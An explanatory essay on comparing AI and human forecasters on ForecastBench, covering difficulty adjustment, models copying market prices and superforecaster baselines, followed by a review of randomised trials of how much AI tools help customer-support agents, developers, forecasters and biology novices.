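About half the questions were "dataset questions", which software generates from a template and a regularly updated data series. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent by a certain date. Each dataset question needs eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years away. The other questions were "market questions", taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These need one forecast each, so a typical set of 20 questions required almost 100 probabilities.

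The original Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The overall score gives dataset questions and market questions equal weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on these questions, matched the public overall by doing better on dataset questions and worse on market questions. Some market questions had not yet resolved, so Karger and colleagues scored those forecasts by their distance from the site's latest crowd forecast.

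### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A newer model with a Brier score of 0.09 may be better than the superforecasters, or it may have had easier questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty.

For market questions, the market's error measures the question's difficulty. Suppose the price is 70 percent on the day forecasts are due, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80 percent has a squared error of 0.04, so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. We can then use adjusted scores to compare two forecasters who have no questions in common.

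*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data and code, calculates an adjusted score for the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, a difference of −0.017. ForecastBench then adds the market's average error on all its questions, 0.077, to return to the usual scale, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of about 0.060.

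Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from forecasters who answered questions in more than one round. These invented scores show how it works:

| Questions from | Superforecasters | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.12 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The superforecasters were 0.03 better than model A in 2024, and model B was 0.03 better than A in 2025, so B rates the same as the superforecasters. Model C was 0.01 better than B in 2026, which puts it 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters even though its raw score is worse than theirs. ForecastBench makes these comparisons for all forecasters at once by fitting one number for each forecaster's accuracy and one for each question's difficulty.

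The method assumes that model A was as good in 2025 as in 2024. But a model's knowledge ends with its training data, and ForecastBench's own runs give models no access to news. If A's error rose by 0.01 because its knowledge was a year older, the method would count that as extra difficulty and give B and C 0.01 too much credit. Without that credit, C would be level with the superforecasters instead of ahead. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. This limits the bias but means that a comparison between 2024 and 2026 needs more links.

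For market questions, the method assumes that prices stay equally accurate over time. If markets have improved since 2024, a system that beats the price by the same margin as the superforecasters did is the better forecaster, but the method would rate them as equal, which favours people.

Both adjustments also assume that a forecaster's advantage is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50 percent. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

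The older the human round is, the more links the comparison needs, and the errors in those links build up. Over four links, a bias of 0.01 in the same direction in each would add up to 0.04, twice the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in October 2025.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human round, so testing more AI systems cannot reduce it. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the round's 57 resolved market questions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.035. That interval will narrow only as the other 33 questions resolve.

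Researchers can avoid the adjustment by giving a new system the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that performed as well as the superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, gives the scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters, on rounds that had already resolved. But with this design, a system with web search may find news from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues built a filter to catch such leaks, but the review still doesn't treat the result as conclusive.

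### Likely parity in July 2026

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported scores on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 50. In March the superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9.

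By July the leading system, from Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters by a margin that could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least this much 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to show that the superforecasters are still better, but they do not show that the systems are equally accurate either.

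Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified system had done before. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like forecasting in some ways, because they often require judgment about unusual, one-off events. AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May on dataset questions, where looking up past figures helps a great deal.

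The institute cautioned that its superforecaster forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time, and that scores may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that many of the systems' confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters' published scores also change, even though their forecasts stay the same. Their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the average market error that ForecastBench adds to everyone's score had risen from 0.056 to 0.077. Only scores from the same date are comparable. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that Cassi was well behind.

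Entering more AI systems also raises the chance that at least one will beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to a survey by the institute who expected this to happen given enough attempts. Suppose ten systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10 percent chance of ranking above them through luck. If their luck were independent, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one did so. The real chance would be lower, because all ten face the same human score and would benefit together if the superforecasters had been unlucky.

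The finding came earlier than most people had expected. In the survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. In March 2026, the institute's trend line pointed to May 2027, or March 2027 when fitted to Brier scores instead of the index. But those dates are for when the scores would meet or cross, and a difference usually becomes too small to detect before then.

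### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which employs professional superforecasters, published a reply within weeks. It sells forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. It was not involved in designing ForecastBench. Many of the reply's factual points come from the institute's own publications, where readers can check them.

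Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute had listed this among its caveats, and its planned new round would replace the old forecasts. The objection doesn't show whether the old baseline favours the AI systems or the humans. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, but the errors in the adjustment could favour either side.

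Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says they did not work in teams and had too little time for so many questions. That leaves out the second half of the nine days, when they could discuss questions and see each other's forecasts. But a few days of discussion among people with dozens of questions each is very different from Good Judgment's work for clients, in which at least 16 superforecasters usually forecast each question, and they revise their forecasts as news comes in.

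Doubling the number of forecasters from 8 to 16 would probably help only a little. The formula for averaged forecasts gives a 17 percent reduction in error variance if the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, and a 6 percent reduction if the correlation is 0.5. Good Judgment's other methods, such as having a separate group challenge the forecast, might add more.

ForecastBench scores both people and AI systems on the forecasts they submitted by the deadline, without later updates. Comparing forecasts made at one moment is reasonable, but it doesn't show who would be more accurate over several months of revisions. Superforecasters are practised at revising, but an AI system can repeat its research every day at little cost.

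The objection about question choice is stronger. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. Dataset questions are quite different, and some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as Good Judgment's examples of whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers now also know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can train their systems on them, which nobody could do before the 2024 round.

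The institute accepts that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, and planned to update those questions in fall 2026. It also planned to add questions that ask for a range of numbers instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Neither change would make ForecastBench a test of the questions that Good Judgment's clients ask, so the parity finding applies to ForecastBench's mix of questions.

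Good Judgment would prefer an open competition in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. It also pointed to Metaculus, which has a fresh human baseline, and wrote that the Metaculus Pros had led "by a large margin". Wilson's summer results show that this lead has since almost disappeared.

### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, AI systems receive a market price with each market question. The price is from when the institute drew up the questions, usually ten days before forecasts are due. A system can score well by repeating this price, because market prices are usually close to the true chances. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that across about one million questions and contracts, forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened,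 with some systematic errors.

Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 closely followed the market prices it was given, with a correlation of 0.994. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. GPT-4.5 was the highest-ranked model at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

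The institute responded with a second leaderboard for models without market prices or other tools. This shows what a model can do unaided, but the strongest systems are on the main leaderboard, where developers may use any method. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and, if the two are far apart, has a language model review the forecast and possibly change it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. At the time, the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

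Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying, and that the leading systems might be doing little more than combining market prices. Dominus tested this by calculating what a forecaster would score by copying the price on every market question. In August 2026 the scores on the Brier Index were:

| Forecast | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
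| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copy of the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all the apparent skill of ForecastBench's own models on market questions came from the market price, and they would have scored better by copying it exactly. Cassi scored 4.3 points higher than a copy of the latest price would, so simple copying doesn't explain its score.

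The superforecasters had also seen the market price, which appeared with all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that a price of 36 percent was "about right". Their score therefore also partly reflects the market's forecasts.

### Information beyond the price

A forecaster who adds information to the market price should beat that price by more than chance would explain. Dominus tested this for 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better.

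Dominus defends using the uncorrected values for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before they made any forecasts, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had done so well on many of the same questions. Its p-value isn't adjusted for that selection, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

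Dominus is a pseudonym, so the author's interests are hard to judge. But the post uses public data, explains how to recompute its numbers and lists its limitations, so its calculations are easier to check than those in most company reports.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) predicts outcomes from the market price alone and from the price and a forecast together, then measures how much the forecast improves the prediction. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still improve the prediction if the forecast includes information missing from the price.

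Across 25 rounds, the AI models added about 0.001 nats per question. Nats are based on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so this is like raising a 60 percent forecast to 60.1 percent. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, which is like raising it to 66 percent. The models' contribution did not grow between 2024 and 2026. On the superforecasters' own 56 market questions, the difference was 0.087 nats, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

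That comparison probably exaggerates the human advantage. The market price had a Brier score of 0.131 in this study, against 0.100 in Dominus's analysis of almost the same questions. Dominus used the price on the day forecasts were due, so Vaticinus Research appears to have used the older price given in the prompt. The superforecasters worked during the days in between and could read the news or look up the latest price, so part of their advantage over the older price may have come from newer information. They beat the older price by 0.044 and the newer one by only 0.017.

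The low figure for AI also comes mainly from ForecastBench's standard model runs, few of which could search for news. Systems from outside teams, some of which can search the web, averaged 0.004, but that result depended heavily on one round. The study is therefore good evidence that basic models have added little to market prices, but much weaker evidence about systems like Cassi's. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it has an interest in the subject, although it used public data.

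Alur and colleagues did find that their system, which searches for news, added information to the market's forecasts. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two beat the market alone. They tested their own system on past events, so the risk of leaked news applies here too. In a smaller test on live markets, where such leaks are impossible, the system was competitive with the market price.

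Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is a September 2025 rate cut, which superforecasters gave a 100 percent chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. One such case is very weak evidence, because if the true chance was 92 percent, a forecaster who said 100 would still look better than the market 92 percent of the time.

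### When people forecast with AI

In July 2024 the best language models were about as accurate as the public, so they were little help to superforecasters. Two years later, de Neufville writes, top forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment uses it throughout its work and recommends combining superforecasters with AI. The 2024 forecasts may therefore understate how well superforecasters can forecast now with their usual tools, even if their own judgment hasn't changed.

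A new human round must either allow or forbid AI help. If the institute allows it, the baseline will measure people and AI together, and a system that matches it will have passed a harder test than the one in 2024. Forbidding it keeps the baseline closer to the old one but takes away tools that forecasters normally use. A ban is also hard to enforce over nine days of work at home.

Suppose the difficulty adjustment predicts that superforecasters will score 0.100 on the new questions, and they score 0.085 with AI help. The improvement could come from the AI tools, from better forecasters or from an error in the adjustment. To test the effect of the tools, the institute could randomly assign half the superforecasters to work without AI. If that half scored 0.100 and the other half scored 0.085, the adjustment would have been correct for unaided forecasters, and the tools would account for the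 improvement. If both halves scored 0.085, the tools would have made no difference, and either the superforecasters had improved or the adjustment had underestimated them.

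## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial randomly assigns half its participants, such as superforecasters, to work with AI tools and half to work without them. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average results. A system can outscore every participant and still produce no uplift, because people may ask it the wrong questions or ignore its answers.

Random assignment matters because people who get an AI system outside a trial usually differ from those who don't. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examines 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, some of whom received an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never received it resolved 1.7. The 0.8 gap overstates the assistant's effect because the agents who received it were resolving 2.0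 an hour beforehand and had since gained experience. After adjusting for both, and for month-to-month changes, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent.

Uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose people score 40 percent unaided, 55 percent with a search engine, and 60 percent with both a search engine and an AI system. The AI system adds 5 points for people who can already search. A trial that compared people using both tools with unaided people would report an uplift of 20 points, 15 of which came from the search engine.

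### Points, ratios and skill

The same system can help novices and experts by different amounts, and the size of the difference depends on how we express it:

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The novices' success rate doubles, but the experts' gain in points is three times as large. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the experts' odds go from 1.5 to 3. By that measure the two groups gain about equally. (In the Elo formula, the gains are worth about 130 and 120 rating points.)

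If 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts each try the task once, the system adds 50 successes among the novices and 150 among the experts. With 10,000 novices, it adds 500. To estimate how many more people will succeed, we need the gain in percentage points and the number of people who will try. A ratio alone is not enough, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the success rate but adds only one success per 1,000 attempts.

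Which group gains more depends on how the system helps. Suppose first that it correctly answers half the questions that its user can't. A novice who knows 10 percent of the answers rises to 55 percent, and an expert who knows 80 percent rises to 90. Now suppose that a task requires both a correct plan and skilled work, and that the system improves only the plan:

| Person | Chance of a correct plan | Chance of carrying it out | Success |
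|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Novice with AI | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert without AI | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Expert with AI | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The novice gains 45 points on the questions but only 6 on the practical task, while the expert gains 10 points on the questions and 27 on the practical task. We can't use a trial with one of these groups to predict the other group's gains.

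### Customer-support agents

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the least skilled customer-support agents gained most from the AI assistant. The lowest fifth by skill resolved 36 percent more problems an hour with it, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

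The assistant was built on OpenAI's GPT-3, and its developers gave extra weight in training to the best agents' conversations. Weaker agents could therefore pick up the best agents' habits from it, but the best agents had little to learn. Some of the benefit seems to have lasted without the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it, although outages were rare and these estimates are noisy.

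The company randomised only a pilot with about 50 people. In the main rollout, managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the estimate depends on the statistical adjustments.

Alibaba later ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant, reported by Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI in Action*. Of 5,940 customer-service agents, 2,895 had access to the assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Both groups kept their usual library of standard replies. Access raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale and shortened chats by about 1 percent. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

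The assistant's effect on ratings differed greatly between agents. The assistant raised ratings by 0.81 for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, by 0.19 for the next fifth and by 0.08 for the middle fifth. It had no clear effect on the second-highest fifth, and it lowered the top fifth's ratings by 0.28. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine of handling several chats at once, because those who used it spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly.

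The figures for the separate fifths need some caution. If the fourth group's effect was zero, the five effects average about 0.16, almost four times the overall effect, which would require the groups to have contributed very unequal amounts of data. Regression to the mean could also have affected the figures if the analysis didn't fully remove it, because agents with unusually high ratings in one month tend to get lower ones in the next, with or without AI. The increase in repeat contacts is harder to explain this way, because the researchers had not sorted agents by repeat contacts. All the agents, including the top fifth, had been in the job for less than a year.

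These estimates measure the effect of access to the assistant. Agents with access used its suggestions in only about 22 percent of their chats. If access affects only people who use the assistant, dividing the effect of access by the increase in use gives the effect of use. Ni and colleagues estimated that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.184 points, more than four times the effect of access. A manager deciding whether to offer the assistant needs the effect of access, because agents will be free to ignore it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since the weakest agents used the assistant about twice as often as the best ones.

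### Forecasters with an assistant

In the forecasting study *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) found no such difference between stronger and weaker participants. They asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was given instructions based on superforecasters' methods. Another had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). The comparison group had an older, weaker model told not to make forecasts.

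On a standardised scale, the comparison group's average error was 0.89. It was 0.68 with the well-instructed assistant and 0.64 with the badly instructed one, or 24 and 28 percent lower. The researchers gave the comparison group a chatbot too, so that every group would engage with the questions to a similar degree. The percentages therefore don't measure uplift over people without AI. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't rule out that the assistants made people do worse than they would have with no AI, though they think this unlikely.

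The biased, badly instructed assistant did surprisingly well mainly because of a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people in the other two groups were far off, perhaps because they confused this figure with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant's higher numbers happened to help. Without that question, the well-instructed assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results, so these figures are weaker evidence than their planned analysis.

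The more skilled half of the participants gained as much as the less skilled half, but the measure of skill was probably too weak to reveal a difference. The researchers based it on three short probability questions and people's guesses about how others would answer them. In the comparison group, the half rated more skilled had errors only 0.06 lower on the main questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

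### Developers who already knew their code

METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers with much less to learn from an assistant. They had an average of five years' experience on their own open-source projects. They chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in ability between developers had little influence on the result.

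When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked with the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These are the expected and measured effects on the time per task:

| Source | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

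Taking 19 percent longer per task means finishing about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour, since 1/1.19 is 0.84.

The developers were free not to use AI even when the rules allowed it. If they had always picked the faster method, being allowed to use AI could not have slowed them down. So they must have used it on some tasks that would have been faster without it, either because they misjudged it or because they found the work less tiring with AI.

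METR (2025) considered its finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than its finding that AI slows developers down. The data support this, since the confidence interval for the measured effect barely excludes zero but is 22 percentage points away from the developers' own estimate.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code contributed to the slowdown, since AI slowed them more on tasks they knew better. In METR's time-horizon research, AI agents likewise compared better with contractors who were new to the code than with maintainers who knew it. The projects in the trial were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected that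 more reliable AI could speed up even these developers.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. METR considers these estimates unreliable because AI had changed who was willing to take part and which tasks they submitted.

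Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the first seven to 9 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31 percent. But the developer may not want to submit those three, because random assignment could mean doing them by hand. If the trial includes only the first seven, it measures a saving of 10 percent. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

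If the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to take part, the measured average uplift is also too low. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI.

Randomisation can't correct for either problem. It makes the tasks done with AI similar to those done without it, but it doesn't make the submitted tasks similar to the ones developers kept back.

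Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is, and the measured benefit of AI would shrink further.

Other problems could have made the estimates too high or too low. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task because they had AI, so the time saved on those tasks doesn't directly measure value. METR judged that the selection effects probably made its estimates too low and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that change. The developers' own reports can't settle the question, because such reports were far off in the first trial.

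METR is considering several changes to its trials. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also make developers less likely to hold tasks back. But people who dislike doing half their work without AI would be even less willing to risk doing all of it that way. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more of them to take part.

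### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials of dangerous capabilities often test whether AI would help people who lack expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, run by the research group Active Site. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled part of a virology workflow.

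Seventy-six people could use the internet with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

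The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. A trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, but only about 150 for a rise from 60 to 75 percent.

The other outcomes suggest that AI may have helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one basic task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI finished about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded. A large benefit from mid-2025 models therefore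 looks unlikely, but a modest benefit, no benefit and a slight loss all remain possible.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the steps follow one another, so a group that gets more people past an early step is likely to stay ahead at later ones even if AI gives no further help.

### Experts, and plans on paper

The weak result for novices doesn't show what experts would gain. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot wrong answers and ask more precise questions. Experts also have the practical skill to carry out a better plan. But they may already know most of what the AI could tell them, as the best support agents apparently did. Only a trial with experts can show which effect is larger, and researchers would have to define and recruit those experts as carefully as they would for a human baseline.

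Most public trials in biology have tested planning or finding information in text, according to Hong and colleagues. In a typical written-plan trial, including those AI developers run on their own models, one group writes a plan using only the internet, and the other can also use the model. Graders then score the plans. Becker and colleagues describe the results of uplift trials on chemical, biological and similar risks as mixed.

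Written trials are cheaper than laboratory trials, but they can involve very few people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, typically one each. Even if ten people produce hundreds of answers, the results reflect only those ten people's abilities and ways of using AI.

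A gain in the quality of written plans can also shrink in the laboratory. Suppose AI raises the share of correct steps in novices' ten-step plans from 70 to 85 percent. If a single mistake ruins the experiment and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct plan rises from about 3 percent to 20 percent. If novices can carry out only one in ten correct plans, their success rate rises from 0.3 percent to 2 percent. Grading each step would give a gain of 15 percentage points, while counting successful experiments would give a gain of less than 2.

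People doing real laboratory work can also notice a failure and try again, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how to handle equipment in ways text can't. The models available in the trial included o3, which outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but novices with access to AI did not gain a clear advantage in the laboratory.

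### Person, AI, or both together

All these trials compare people who have an AI system with people who have none or a weaker one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate this comparison from one with the better of the person and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with two tasks from an earlier experiment, which used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for both:

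| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with person | Compared with AI | Compared with the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

The hotel task shows the larger uplift, but people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. They must have rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. On the bird task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

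If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. People working with AI came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A meta-analysis combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments used different measures, it expressed each effect in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would be about 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

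When the AI was better than the person, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, so it must have beaten the AI alone by even more.

The comparison with the better of the two is slightly stricter than it looks, because researchers use the same noisy results to decide which is better. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly 70 percent accurate, and chance typically moves each measured score by 3 points. The higher score will then average 71.7 percent, so a combination that was also 70 percent accurate would appear worse than the better of the two. This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good and the experiment is small.

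Most of the early experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results. In October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

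Human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage of the review, so errors by the AI agents could have affected these figures. The review also included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models. The second comparison uses only 171 results because more than nine in ten had no test of the AI alone. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the AI's work or made it worse.

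Which comparison matters depends on the available choices. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, a hospital needs to know whether doctors diagnose better with AI than without it. A company that is free to automate a job also needs to know how well AI does the job alone. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want to know what a model adds to the tools people already have. Testing AI alone on the same tasks adds little to the cost of a trial when the work is done on a computer, but it would require a robot for hands-on laboratory work.

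## What a claim of superhuman performance establishes

People call an AI system superhuman when it does a task better than humans can. The word leaves open which humans, and what help they may use. From weakest to strongest, it can mean any of these claims:

| The system is better than | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The average of a sample | A difference in average scores too large for chance, and a description of the sample |
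| Most experts | Separate scores for enough experts to show that the system beats more than half the field |
| The best individual | A comparison on new tasks with people whose earlier results put them at the top |
| The best team with its usual tools | The same, with people free to confer, divide the work and use their own software |
| Anyone free to study it | Long access for skilled people who gain by finding weaknesses, and attacks by programs trained to find them |

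Beating the average does not always mean beating most people. If four experts score 80 percent and a fifth scores 30 percent, their average is 70 percent. A system that scores 75 percent beats that average but outscores only one of the five experts.

A result may not support even the weakest claim, that a system is better than the average person it was compared with. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters, with five raters judging each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the judgments. If all 500 judgments were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 47 to 56 percent, so the result doesn't show that the model was better than the average debater. The model ranked sixth of the 21 participants by performance score, but each person had only about five debates, so the ranking is imprecise.

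The claim of outperforming most experts is better supported for OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's system beat the best individual at the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, but that was a single contest. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are the closest example of a team with its usual tools, and in spring 2026 the top bot still trailed their combined forecast. KataGo fails the last test, because an amateur learned to beat it with the ring attack.

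### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

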